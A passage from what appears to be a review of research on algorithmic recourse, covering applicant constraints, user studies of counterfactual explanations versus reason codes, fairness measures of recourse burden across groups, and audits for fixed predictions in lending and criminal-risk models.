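Following one decision-maker's advice can also hurt an applicant's chances with another. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe an academic who fails to get any job and asks the hiring committees how to improve her chances. The research universities tell her to publish more, and in more prestigious venues, while the small liberal arts colleges tell her to stop publishing and build up a longer record of undergraduate teaching. Each recommendation may be correct, and feasible by the committee's own estimate, but following one rules out the other. No employer's cost function includes the jobs she would lose elsewhere by taking its advice. Barocas and colleagues make the general criticism that advice about one decision assumes the features to be changed matter only to that decision.

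Their list also includes assumptions about the model. The model must stay the same over time, and moving further in the recommended direction must never hurt. The second assumption can fail in a complicated model. Such a model might accept a person with twelve credit accounts but reject her with eleven or fourteen, so if she opened two extra accounts to be safe, she would be rejected. The advice also treats the decision as a yes or no. A lender may offer a loan at 9% to one customer and 19% to another, so the easiest route to acceptance could lead to the worst terms.

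### Asking applicants what they can change

*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* proposes asking applicants what they can change before generating any recommendation, because an applicant who can only react to suggestions may first have to go through several that are impossible for her. Applicants mark the features they cannot change (hard constraints) and can also rank or score the rest by difficulty (soft constraints). A solver then searches only among the changes the applicant has left open and penalizes the ones she finds hard.

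The researchers tested how limits on what applicants can change affect the supply of recommendations, using a partly artificial set of loan applicants modelled on German credit records. Applicants could in principle change four features: their income, their savings, and the size and duration of the loan. For each applicant, the researchers made some of these features, chosen at random, unavailable. They ran an exact solver, which was given the true causal equations and could recommend only changes leading to a realistic profile, meaning one at least as likely in the data as the applicant's current profile. They also ran a much faster neural network, which favoured realistic profiles but did not require them.

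| Features each applicant could change | Exact solver: applicants with a valid recommendation | Exact solver: average cost | Fast method: applicants with a valid recommendation | Fast method: applicants with a realistic profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 0.057 | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 0.070 | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 0.078 | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 0.077 | 83.6% | 25.8% |

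With the exact solver, the share of applicants who had any valid recommendation fell from nearly all to about a fifth. The fast method went on producing recommendations, but more and more of them led to combinations of features that hardly anyone has (last column), such as very large savings on a small income. It is doubtful that a real person could reach such a profile.

The average cost column is the most worrying because it hardly changes. It covers only valid recommendations, so it excludes applicants who have lost all recourse. A lender that monitored this average would see a slight increase while most of its rejected applicants lost any way to get approved.

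Soft constraints caused far fewer failures. When applicants ranked the features by difficulty but ruled none out, the exact solver still found valid recommendations for 95.9% of them. Using the rankings reduced the share of applicants told to change the feature they found hardest from 61.4% to between 38.7% and 49.2%, depending on how steeply the cost rose with difficulty. If some of these applicants could not change that feature at all, their recommendations were worthless. The paper concludes that systems should ask which features applicants cannot change and which are hard to change, and keep the two answers separate.

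The researchers simulated every constraint and preference without involving real applicants, so the 22% does not estimate how many people a real lender would leave without a usable recommendation. Random constraints may also be less restrictive than real ones, since a person who can't raise her income probably can't raise her savings either, and such limits may be more common in some social groups than in others. Still, the result shows that assuming everyone can change the same features greatly overstates how available recourse is. On a second set of records, from real loan applicants, ruling out features at random cut the fast method's success rate from 88.0% to 75.3%.

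### Whether people prefer the smallest change

Researchers have designed hundreds of ways to generate counterfactuals but have seldom tested them on people. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) cites a review by Keane and colleagues of over 100 methods, which found that only 21% had been tested with users. Researchers left the assumption that people want the smallest change largely unexamined.

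Tominaga and colleagues ran an experiment with 362 people in Japan who had paid work, no existing loans and an interest in borrowing to buy a car. Each participant imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income and submitted 16 personal details. Two weeks later, everyone received a rejection and five recommendations. To build these, the researchers compared the participant with real people who earned enough to pass the lender's rule. One recommendation involved the fewest changes, one had the smallest total change, and the researchers picked the other three at random. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each recommendation was a reasonable explanation for the rejection and whether they would carry it out. After discarding recommendations with changes that participants called impossible, the researchers had 1,738 pairs of ratings.

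People were no more likely to accept a plan as a reasonable explanation when it had fewer changes or when the summed size of the changes was smaller. Some participants found small changes insulting to their intelligence. One wrote "That's it?" after learning that a university degree instead of a junior college diploma would have changed the outcome. Another participant got a plan with ten changes, including a promotion from ordinary employee to company president, and gave it the top rating because the two careers were so different. Large gaps between the plan and their present situation led some people to blame themselves. One participant wrote "Because I realize how much I'm not enough" in response to a plan that included a doctorate and two side jobs.

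Participants were most willing to act when the recommended changes were smallest. They said they could start on an easy plan straight away, and one who only had to adjust working hours would have done it "in a heartbeat". Willingness fell as the changes grew and then levelled off, so people were about equally reluctant whether a plan was hard or very hard. The usual formulas can therefore identify a very easy plan when one exists, but they are much less useful for choosing between demanding plans, which are the only kind available to an applicant far from the decision boundary.

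The finding about acceptance is hard to interpret. The imaginary lender's only rule, which the researchers did not reveal, was to refuse any loan larger than a quarter of the applicant's income. Income was not among the 16 details, so none of the plans mentioned the real reason for the rejection. One participant, whose plan was to work from home for two to four hours a day instead of under two, found this unconvincing, and the change would indeed not have affected the decision. People might accept small changes that do explain the decision. This objection applies less to the ratings of willingness, but those record only what people said they would do about a hypothetical car loan.

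### Instructions compared with reason codes

Because ratings don't measure whether advice leads to good plans, Upadhyay and colleagues gave people a planning task in which a plan could succeed or fail. Participants in their three experiments acted as career counsellors for college students who had been turned down for internships. Each student had between zero and five stars in each of four skills, and a simple formula that participants never saw decided who got the internship. The counsellor could choose up to four courses over three semesters, and each course added one star. The students were short of money and at risk of eviction, so the counsellor had to get them accepted as fast as possible. Participants earned a bonus of ten cents for a successful plan that took one semester, five cents for one that took two, and one cent for one that took three.

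In the first experiment, 100 participants saw either a counterfactual, a set of star ratings that would have succeeded, or reason codes, which ranked the three most important skills. Neither the formula nor the explanations reflected the course schedule. The researchers arranged some schedules to let the student complete the recommended courses in two semesters. In others, those courses took three, although a different combination of courses would have succeeded in two.

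| Explanation compared with reason codes | Success rate | Semesters when the advice suited the schedule | Semesters when it did not | Preferred it to reason codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% v 77.2% | 2.00 v 2.08 | 2.90 v 2.47 | 74% |
| Bars showing each skill's weight | 81.0% v 79.2% | 2.09 v 2.06 | 2.62 v 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% v 72.3% | 2.00 v 2.01 | 2.95 v 2.36 | 75% |

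Upadhyay and colleagues expected counterfactuals to produce more successful applications than reason codes, since counterfactuals spell out a combination that works, but they found no significant difference. Counterfactuals saved a little time when the recommended courses suited the schedule and added much more when they did not. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, so the average of 2.90 for counterfactuals on the awkward schedules means that about nine in ten took three, compared with about half of those based on reason codes. These averages leave out failed plans. If success rates on the awkward schedules were close to the overall rates, roughly 8% of students whose counsellors saw a counterfactual got the internship within two semesters, against about 41% with reason codes.

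The participants' comments help to explain the gap. Most of those who saw a counterfactual followed it. Those who saw reason codes had to work out their own plan, and they more often noticed when each skill was available. If the most important skill was offered only in a late semester, many of them made up for it with the next skill on the list. A real applicant might reasonably do the same. In an example from Upadhyay and colleagues, a bank tells a woman to earn $10,000 more, but her childcare duties rule out extra shifts. If she knew that her use of credit also counted heavily, she might start paying for some purchases with a debit card.

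The second experiment added a bar for each skill to the reason codes, with longer bars for more important skills. This did not raise the success rate significantly, and it made plans slightly slower on the awkward schedules. Some participants saw that one bar was far longer than the others and chose that skill even though it meant waiting.

Two counterfactuals did better than one, raising the success rate in the third experiment to 88.1%, compared with 72.3% for reason codes. They also saved time when one of the two suited the schedule, taking an average of 2.13 semesters instead of 2.34. This is good evidence for giving applicants a list of alternatives, as Ustun and colleagues proposed. But when both options took three semesters, nearly everyone followed one of them, and some wrote that they had no choice, although there was a faster combination that neither counterfactual mentioned. In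 that case, a student who has time to wait should still want the counterfactuals, but reason codes are probably better for someone who has to finish quickly, for example because she will lose her flat in the summer.

In all three experiments, about three-quarters of participants preferred the alternative to reason codes. They liked exact numbers and felt these made the task easier, but their preferences poorly predicted how quickly they got students accepted. A lender that chose its notice format by surveying customers could well pick the one that served them worse.

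It is unclear how far these results extend to real applicants. The participants were planning for invented students with a few cents at stake, and choosing a course with one click counted as passing it. A real applicant has to do the studying or saving and may stop halfway. She also knows far more about her own life than a counsellor learns about a student from a page of instructions, which could make her quicker to depart from bad advice. The formula was also unusually easy to summarise because every skill had one fixed weight. A ranked list might help much less if each feature's importance depended on all the others. Upadhyay and colleagues show that counterfactuals can fail in this way, and they accept that the favourable results may not carry over to other settings. To learn how often such failures happen, a lender would have to randomly assign different notices to real rejected applicants,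 then track who reapplied, what they had done in the meantime and whether they were accepted.

Upadhyay and colleagues also question a restriction in their own experiments, that applicants may not see the full rule. If the counsellors could have typed in any set of courses and learned whether it would succeed, they could have found the fast combination without an explanation. Banks are unlikely to offer such a tool, partly to protect their models and partly because they expect applicants to game them. But the tool would not need a cost function, because the applicant, who knows about the childcare and the eviction notice, would weigh the options herself.

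## How the burden differs between groups

Comparing rejection rates can miss differences in how much rejected applicants from each group must do to qualify. Suppose a lender requires £3,000 in savings and rejects 40 of 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Every rejected applicant in group A has £2,000 and can save £100 a week, so they need 10 weeks to qualify. Every rejected applicant in group B has £1,000 and can save £50 a week, so they need 40 weeks. Group B's applicants need four times as long because they have twice as much left to save and save half as fast.

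The harm here is the extra time and effort that group B must put in to get the same loan as group A. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between groups that start further from approval and groups that find each step harder, and gives a real example of the second kind. Many universities let academics of either sex stop the tenure clock, the countdown to a decision on a permanent post, for a year after the birth of a child. The gap between the shares of men and women who got tenure then grew. The suggested reason is that women did more of the childcare, while men got more research done in the extra year.

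### Whom each measure counts

Researchers measure these differences in several ways, and the answer depends heavily on whom they include in the average. Ustun and colleagues observed that the average effort of recourse can vary between groups, and Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, turned the observation into a test of fairness. Let *r* be the cost of the easiest change that would get a rejected person accepted, and let A⁻ and B⁻ be the rejected members of each group. The test compares the two averages:

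gap = |average *r* in A⁻ − average *r* in B⁻|

A model passes if the gap is close to zero. In the savings example it is 30 weeks.

Equality of effort compares similar people instead of whole groups. The original version, published by Huan and colleagues in 2020, takes a single feature, such as a credit score, and finds people in both groups who resemble a given applicant. It then calculates how high the feature would have to be for each set of people to reach a chosen success rate. Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler, in *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse*, allow several features to change and compare the average effort recourse requires of similar people who were rejected. In German credit records, they found that the protected group, defined by sex, needed about 1.3 times as much effort as everyone else. When they compared each member of that group only with the most similar fifth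 of applicants, the ratio rose to about 3. The higher figure is less certain because it rests on small sets of people, but it suggests that a group average can hide larger differences between people with similar files.

Milli and colleagues define social burden as the average cost of getting accepted among everyone who deserves to be, such as all the applicants who would repay a loan. If *b*(*x*) is the least a person must do to be accepted, and *y* = 1 means that she would repay, then

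social burden = E[*b*(*x*) | *y* = 1]

The social burden measure assigns zero cost to people the lender already accepts. Milli and colleagues devised it to study lenders that raise their thresholds because applicants game the system. They prove, for a broad class of cost functions, that a lender can't gain accuracy by raising its threshold without increasing the social burden, because honest people who would have repaid must also meet the higher threshold.

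A second example shows how far the measures can diverge. Each group again has 100 applicants, of whom 80 would repay. The lender rejects 20 people from group A, 8 of whom would have repaid, and 60 from group B, 44 of whom would have repaid. Everyone rejected needs 20 weeks to qualify.

| Measure | Who is in the average | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost among the rejected | Rejected applicants | 20 weeks | 20 weeks |
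| Average cost across the group | All applicants, with accepted ones at zero | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Social burden | All who would repay, with accepted ones at zero | 2 weeks | 11 weeks |

The lender passes Gupta's test perfectly, and 90% of the people it accepts from each group repay. Yet creditworthy members of group B have to do, on average, more than five times as much to get a loan as creditworthy members of group A. Those 44 people can't appeal by claiming that their data are wrong, because the data are accurate and the error is in the prediction.

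Social burden is the most informative of the three for this purpose but the hardest to calculate. A lender doesn't learn whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so it can only estimate the bottom row. Researchers avoid this problem by using datasets that record an outcome for everyone. They also use the term "social burden" inconsistently. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* uses it to mean the difference between groups in the middle row.

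### Fair decisions and fair recourse

Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, connect these measures to the standard tests of whether a model's decisions are fair. Since accepted people bear no cost, the averages for a group *s* split into two factors:

average cost across *s* = (average cost among the rejected) × (1 − acceptance rate)

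social burden of *s* = (average cost among qualified people who were rejected) × (1 − true positive rate)

The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the model accepts. In the table, group B's social burden is 20 × 44/80 = 11 weeks.

Two common fairness tests, statistical parity and equality of opportunity, leave out the cost to rejected applicants. The first requires equal acceptance rates, and the second requires equal true positive rates. The savings example satisfies statistical parity, but the average cost across the whole group is 4 weeks for A and 16 for B. Requiring equal average cost among the rejected leaves out how often each group is rejected. Barrainkua and colleagues showed this on artificial data with a model trained by Gupta's method. Costs among the rejected were similar for the two groups, but clearly different once acceptance rates were included.

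Boxer and Neill (2025), in *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles*, found the same problem in a simulated mortgage market. They trained a model to equalise the burden of recourse between men and women, and the burden was almost equal. But in a sample of its decisions, the model rejected 90% of the creditworthy women and 70% of the creditworthy men. It also accepted 18% of the uncreditworthy men and none of the uncreditworthy women.

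### Equalising the average

To equalise the minimum cost of recourse between groups, a lender has to move the decision boundary itself. Gupta and colleagues explain that changing only the advice, for instance by giving group A harder recommendations, would fail because applicants in group A could ignore it and take an easier route that still leads to acceptance.

Gupta and colleagues reduce this gap by penalizing it when they train the model. Across four datasets, a linear version reduced the gap by 0% to 29% on unseen data, compared with 52% to 90% on the training data. A more flexible version reduced it by 23% to 55% on unseen data. Accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point. These gains are useful but modest, and the distances used to measure them include changes to features that nobody can change, because Gupta and colleagues drop the set of permitted actions that Ustun and colleagues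 used.

Some critics object that equalising recourse lowers the standard for disadvantaged people. Gupta and colleagues reply that this assumes the standard was right to begin with. Their reply is strongest for people like the 44 in the second example, whom the lender should have accepted. It is weaker for applicants who would default, because making a loan easier to get may not help them.

Moving the boundary can also upset the advice. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* contains a simulation in which a lender keeps applying Gupta's method over time.<br>

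In one run from this 2024 paper, rejected applicants initially had to raise one of two features. Fifteen steps later they had to lower both, so anyone who had followed the original advice would have moved in the wrong direction. A single run doesn't show how often this happens.

A lender can also close or narrow the gap between the averages without helping anyone. In the savings example, it could close the gap by making group A save for 40 weeks too, or narrow it by rejecting more of group B. Suppose it adds a requirement that 40 more members of group B fail but could each meet in two weeks. The average among group B's rejected applicants drops from 40 weeks to 21, although 40 people are worse off and nobody is better off. An average that includes group B's accepted applicants would show the harm, because it rises from 16 weeks to 16.8.

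### Lowering the highest burden

Barrainkua and colleagues therefore propose judging a system by the burden of its worst-off group, as well as by the gap. Their training method, MISOB (short for "minimax social burden"), starts with an ordinary model. It calculates the cost of recourse, *b*, for every qualified person in the training data, then retrains the model with extra weight on those who face high costs, and repeats. With *N* people in the data, person *i* gets the weight

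1 + α · *N* · *b*ᵢ / (sum of all *b*)

The designer chooses α, which was 0.3 in the main experiments. Among 1,000 people, someone who bears 1% of the total burden would have a weight of 4, while someone who bears none would have a weight of 1.

Barrainkua and colleagues tested MISOB on three datasets. Adult contains 1994 United States census data for predicting who earns over $50,000, and the other two concern credit. They compared MISOB with an ordinary model and with a method that enforces equality of opportunity by randomly reversing some decisions. The table shows results averaged over ten runs, using a neural network and one method of generating recommendations. Costs are distances between sets of data and have no natural unit, so they can be compared only within a row.

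| Data and groups | Highest burden: ordinary model | Highest burden: equal opportunity enforced | Highest burden: MISOB | Gap: ordinary model | Gap: MISOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 4.56 | 4.96 | 3.01 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Adult, gender | 4.73 | 24.46 | 2.59 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Adult, race and gender combined | 5.13 | 5.12 | 3.37 | 1.79 | 1.32 |
| German credit, age | 30.92 | 51.46 | 13.78 | 5.07 | 1.36 |
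| Give Me Some Credit, age | 3.27 | 5.32 | 1.65 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

MISOB lowered the highest burden in every row, and accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point. It also lowered the highest burden with the other two recourse methods tested. Enforcing equality of opportunity usually made matters worse. For gender in the Adult data, it equalised the true positive rates of men and women at 0.00, meaning the model accepted virtually no qualified person from either group.

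The race row shows why the choice of measure matters. Under the ordinary model, both groups had a burden of about 4.5. Under MISOB, one had a burden of about 3.0 and the other about 2.2. The gap grew, but both groups were better off, so it would be hard to justify going back to the ordinary model for the sake of equality.

In the same row, the lowest true positive rate of any racial group rose from 27% to 52% with MISOB. If the same group was worst off throughout, the average cost for each qualified person whom the model rejected was about 6.2 before and 6.3 after. MISOB would then have achieved nearly all of the improvement by accepting more qualified people, and those whom the model still rejected would have faced recommendations about as hard as before.

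MISOB doesn't use group membership, so a lender doesn't have to collect data on race and can check new combinations of groups without retraining. But this also means the procedure doesn't specifically direct help to the worst-off group, which gained in these tests but isn't guaranteed to elsewhere. The credit results are also less reliable than they appear in the table. In the German data, the highest burden varied so much between runs that its standard deviation was larger than its average for both the ordinary model and MISOB. In Give Me Some Credit, the model was right only 56% of the time on data split evenly between the two outcomes.

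### Building recourse into the model

Boxer and Neill also change the model, but they optimise more quantities. They score each person's burden from 0 to 1. Accepted people score 0, rejected people with no route to acceptance score 1, and other rejected people fall in between according to the cost of recourse. They also calculate "excess burden", which is how much higher a person's score is than it would be if she belonged to the other group. They estimate this with a causal model that predicts how her other features would have differed. If a woman scores 0.7 and her imagined male counterpart scores 0.4, her excess burden is 0.3 and his is zero.

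Training then minimises the sum of prediction errors, burden, excess burden, and the difference in average excess burden between the groups. Boxer and Neill calculate that difference separately for qualified and unqualified people, so that a low burden on one cannot offset a high burden on the other. They also add a penalty for accepting unqualified people, because accepting people is the quickest way to remove their burden.

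The table compares their method with an ordinary model and with one trained to equalise average cost. The error rate gives equal weight to wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting people, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Data and groups | Training | Error rate | Rejected people with a route | Gap between groups in that share | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mortgages, gender | Ordinary | 0.514 | 65.3% | 20.3 points | 0.089 |
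| | Equal cost | 0.511 | 77.1% | 11.7 points | 0.089 |
| | Burden-based | 0.511 | 99.9% | 0.1 points | 0.058 |
| German credit, gender | Ordinary | 0.408 | 97.5% | 1.4 points | 0.083 |
| | Equal cost | 0.414 | 95.7% | 3.1 points | 0.078 |
| | Burden-based | 0.429 | 99.3% | 0.5 points | 0.055 |
| Law school, race | Ordinary | 0.414 | 76.6% | 50.7 points | 0.194 |
| | Equal cost | 0.419 | 68.1% | 93.1 points | 0.149 |
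| | Burden-based | 0.450 | 100.0% | 0.0 points | 0.119 |

The law school results are the strongest evidence against relying on equal average cost. Training a model to equalize average cost gave nearly all rejected applicants in one racial group a route to acceptance, but hardly any in the other. The average leaves out people without a route, since they have no cost to count. Training based on burden gave everyone a route and also lowered the average cost.

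Boxer and Neill report no statistically significant loss of performance, but on the law school data the error rate rose from 0.414 to 0.450, which eliminates about two-fifths of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. In the mortgage simulation, all three models did slightly worse than guessing. A model with no predictive power can offer everybody an easy route to approval without losing accuracy, so the simulation is little help in estimating how much accuracy a lender with a useful model would have to give up.

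### When everyone shares one cost formula

All of these experiments assume that a given change is equally hard for both groups. Gupta and colleagues set the cost of every feature to 1, Raimondi and colleagues weight the features equally, Barrainkua and colleagues use plain distance, and Boxer and Neill divide each change by the range of the feature. In the savings example, group A is £1,000 short and group B is £2,000 short, so a formula of this kind would make group B's burden twice as large, when it is really four times as large. If both groups had started with £2,000, the formula would have shown no difference, even though group B would have needed 20 weeks and group A only 10. A lender using any of these methods could therefore report equal burdens while one group still found each step harder.

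Milli and colleagues show what this leaves out. Suppose that qualified people in the two groups have identical features, but every change costs group B κ times as much. Then

social burden of B − social burden of A = (κ − 1) × social burden of A

If κ is 2 and group A's burden is 3 weeks, group B's is 6. If the lender raises its threshold and group A's burden rises to 5 weeks, group B's rises to 10. The ratio stays the same, but the gap grows from 3 weeks to 5.

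Real groups may well differ in both ways. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Even when they assumed that raising a score by one point is equally hard for everyone, the gap in social burden widened as the threshold rose. They add that this assumption is probably too generous, because paying off debt is easier on a higher income and the wage gap between Black and white Americans persists.

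A case study in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* supports the same concern. Allowing for what each person could change revealed differences in cost between social groups that the usual assumptions had obscured. A separate formula for each group would help only if somebody had measured the real costs, and it would still misjudge a member of group A who can save only £20 a week. Asking applicants about their own limits avoids that mistake, but a lender would have to compare the answers across groups to notice any differences between them.

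### Recourse and segregation

Differences in advice could also lead groups to different outcomes. Barrainkua and colleagues cite Gao and Lakkaraju's *On the Impact of Algorithmic Recourse on Social Segregation* (2023) for the claim that recourse can make social segregation worse. Suppose the easiest route to approval is to ask for a smaller loan for most rejected women, and to earn more for most rejected men. If all applicants follow the lender's advice, women will mostly end up with small loans and men with large ones, even if each recommendation is the best one for the person who receives it.

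Yetukuri and colleagues (2024) recommend steering people towards accepted members of their own group, which should make the advice more realistic but might preserve differences between the groups. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* identifies a reason advice may instead steer people towards the majority's profile. Lenders update their models, and advice is more likely to still work after an update if it leads to a profile that many accepted people already share, which is usually that of the majority. In experiments on 36 datasets, advice that was more reliable after updates generally came with larger differences in burden between groups. In hiring, such advice might favour formal degrees and unbroken careers over self-taught skills. A minority applicant who follows it may end up looking more like everyone else the employer accepts, but she will have had to change more than they did.

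## When no available change would reverse the decision

Some rejected applicants have a fixed prediction, meaning that no change open to them would reverse it. They are shut out, and they may also waste months working on the features listed in their rejection letters. A different model might not have excluded them, and telling them in the letter that no change would help might have prevented the wasted effort.

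### How a prediction becomes fixed

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, give a toy example with 160 past borrowers and two features, age and savings.

| Borrowers | Repaid | Did not repay | Most accurate decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60, savings below $60,000 | 10 | 40 | Reject |
| Under 60, savings of $60,000 or more | 30 | 10 | Accept |
| 60 or over, savings below $60,000 | 10 | 20 | Reject |
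| 60 or over, savings of $60,000 or more | 10 | 30 | Reject |

A rejected applicant under 60 can get the loan by saving up, but the model rejects older applicants whether or not they have savings, so a 65-year-old can't change the decision. The model predicts repayment correctly for 120 of the 160 borrowers, or 75%, and no other rule based on age and savings does better. But 20 of the 70 older borrowers repaid, and the model would have rejected those 20 whatever they did.

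In this example, the lender could stop using age and accept anyone with $60,000. Everyone would then have recourse, but accuracy would fall to 62.5%, and 30 of the 40 older savers it accepted would default.

Other fixed predictions come from a careless choice of features and are much easier to remove. When Ustun and colleagues audited their models of credit-card customers, some models gave everyone recourse, while others that were about as accurate left some people with none. They reran the audit with different features treated as changeable and traced the problem to one feature, whether the person had ever defaulted on a loan. Nobody can undo a past default, but if the lender recorded only recent defaults, people could regain recourse by keeping up their payments and waiting.

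Ustun and colleagues also prove that a linear model gives everyone recourse if it uses only actionable features and doesn't make the same decision about everybody. This guarantee no longer holds if even one feature is unchangeable. Suppose a lender gives one point for each of three yes-or-no features and requires all three points. Anyone who lacks a feature she can't acquire will be rejected, whatever her other two scores. Raising the threshold can also remove some applicants' recourse, even if the model's weights stay the same.

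The result also depends on how far the auditor assumes each feature can change. If income could rise without limit, almost any linear model that rewards income would give everyone a theoretical route to acceptance, including people who would have to go from $50,000 a year to $1 million. Ustun and colleagues prefer loose limits, so that auditors don't declare a prediction fixed too readily, and rely on the cost function to identify absurd routes. An audit with loose limits therefore undercounts the people who have no realistic way to get accepted.

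### Testing whether a route exists

For linear models, an integer-programming solver can prove that no available change would reverse the decision. For more complicated models, Kothari and colleagues list every profile a person could reach, known as her reachable set, and run the model on each one. If the model rejects them all, the prediction is fixed. The method works for any model, even one whose inner workings the auditor can't see, but only when features take a limited number of values. Income in dollars, savings in dollars and months in a job alone produce too many combinations to list.

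Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, replace the full list with a random sample. The auditor writes down what can change and how, for example that education can only increase, or that a person with no past arrests can't have a past felony. A computer then draws profiles that obey these rules and runs the model on each. A single acceptance proves that a route exists. If there are none, the auditor can conclude only that routes are rare. To claim with error rate α that fewer than a share τ of reachable profiles lead to acceptance, she needs a sample of size *n*, all rejected, where

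*n* > log α / log(1 − τ)

With α at 5% and τ at 1%, this comes to 299 profiles.

In a trial on German credit records, where the researchers could also calculate the true answers, they set τ at 10% and drew 30 profiles per person. The test identified 88.0% of the unresponsive predictions and raised false alarms in 0.1% of cases. But a prediction can be unresponsive in this sense without being fixed. If one in 500 of an applicant's reachable profiles would be accepted, a sample of 299 will miss them all about 55% of the time. The auditor would then report that the applicant had practically no recourse, even though a route existed, possibly an easy one.

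### Defendants with a cleared record

Cheon, Stewart and colleagues applied their test to US Department of Justice records on 29,400 defendants from New York State. The records contained 14 features covering criminal history, demographics, sentences and participation in programmes. The models predicted whether each person would be rearrested within three years of release. The test allowed past arrests and the other criminal history counts to fall to zero and participation in programmes to rise, while everything else stayed the same.

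Ustun and colleagues argue that if a model uses age and criminal history to predict reoffending, clearing a defendant's history should be enough to reverse a prediction that they will reoffend. Otherwise, the model predicts, based on age alone, that some defendants will reoffend. A test based on this argument evaluates the model rather than offering advice, since defendants cannot erase their arrests.

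Cheon, Stewart and colleagues report that 17.3% of the defendants predicted to reoffend had fixed predictions. But they also count 5,084 fixed predictions, which is 17.3% of all 29,400 defendants. If that count is right, the share among those predicted to reoffend must be higher, unless the model predicted that nearly everyone would reoffend. A simpler model also produced fixed predictions, so the complexity of the formula did not cause them.

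To find the cause, the researchers lifted one restriction at a time and measured how many more reachable profiles led to a favourable prediction. Lifting the restrictions on age at release and on a label marking the person as a drug abuser made the largest difference. They concluded that the model was relying on these two features instead of criminal history, and that removing them would largely solve the problem. Removing them might also make the predictions less accurate, since designers often include features such as age to improve accuracy. The drug label may be easier to fix. The researchers assumed it was permanent, like a record of having ever defaulted, but a system that updated it after someone recovered might leave fewer people with fixed predictions.

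A similar flaw went unnoticed for years in a risk score developed by the Pennsylvania Sentencing Commission, which predicted that every male defendant under 21 would reoffend, whatever his record. The formula was simple, its designers meant experts to examine it, and outside auditors reviewed it periodically, but the flaw was found only when researchers looked for fixed predictions. The rule would stop applying to a 20-year-old when he turned 21, but he might be sentenced before then.

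### Reasons without recourse

A lender that never tests for fixed predictions still sends every rejected applicant a list of reasons. Lenders often choose these reasons with SHAP or LIME. SHAP divides the gap between the applicant's score and a typical score among the features. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near the applicant's data and uses each feature's weight in that formula. The lender then lists the features with the largest shares or weights, usually up to four.

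In the toy example, the model accepts 40 of the 160 borrowers, or 25%. For a 65-year-old applicant with no savings, either her age or her lack of savings alone would bring the acceptance rate down from 25% to zero, so SHAP attributes 12.5 percentage points to each. A letter naming both would describe the model accurately, but if she saved $60,000 and reapplied, the lender would reject her again. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun call this problem "reasons without recourse".

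They propose choosing features by a responsiveness score instead. Let *A*ⱼ(*x*) be the changes that a person with data *x* can make to feature *j*, together with any effects on other features. Her score for that feature is

μⱼ(*x*) = Pr(*f*(*x* + *a*) = +1 | *a* ∈ *A*ⱼ(*x*))

A feature's score is the share of possible changes to it that would get the applicant accepted. In the paper's example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would accept her with two loans, reject her with one and accept her with none. Two of the three possible changes to her loans would succeed, so that feature scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would succeed, so it scores 1. She can't change her age, so it scores 0. Her notice would list the guarantor first and the loans second, and leave out age.

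The score gives every possible change equal weight, however hard it is, so it is not her chance of success. She may have nobody willing to act as guarantor. If she pays off two loans, the lender will reject her, but the list doesn't show this. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun describe the score as an upper limit, since real people face restrictions that the data don't show. But a restriction can also raise the score. If this applicant can afford to repay only one loan, her one possible change succeeds and her score rises from 2/3 to 1. A score of zero is more dependable, because removing options can't create a way to get approved. When every feature scores zero, either the prediction is fixed or she would have to change several features together.

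Cheon, Friedler and Ustun measured how common these situations are in three sets of loan records: home-equity credit lines (HELOC), German credit, and Give Me Some Credit. They ruled out only changes that were plainly impossible. Logistic regression is a linear model, while random forests and XGBoost combine many decision trees.

| Data | Model | Rejected applicants who could succeed by changing one feature | Who would have to change several | With a fixed prediction |
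|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Logistic regression | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% |
| | Random forest | 31.7% | 37.0% | 31.3% |
| | XGBoost | 25.3% | 21.6% | 53.1% |
| German credit | Logistic regression | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% |
| | Random forest | 48.0% | 23.4% | 28.6% |
| | XGBoost | 68.2% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% |
| | Random forest | 93.2% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
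| | XGBoost | 76.0% | 12.5% | 11.5% |

On the HELOC data, the three models rejected similar shares of applicants, between 56% and 58%, but XGBoost gave fixed predictions to more than half of those it rejected and logistic regression to fewer than a quarter. Random forests gave almost nobody a fixed prediction on the largest dataset but did worst on the German records. No type of model was consistently best, so a lender would have to test its own model to know how many rejected applicants receive fixed predictions.

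The next table shows how often a notice listed no feature that could reverse the decision by itself. The last column gives the share of rejected applicants for whom no single change would work, which is the lowest rate any method could reach if it sent all of them a notice.

| Data and model | LIME | SHAP | LIME, changeable features only | SHAP, changeable features only | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
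| HELOC, logistic regression | 92.7% | 77.3% | 76.8% | 70.3% | 59.0% |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 93.2% | 82.3% | 80.0% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| German, logistic regression | 91.7% | 100.0% | 59.4% | 65.1% | 25.8% |
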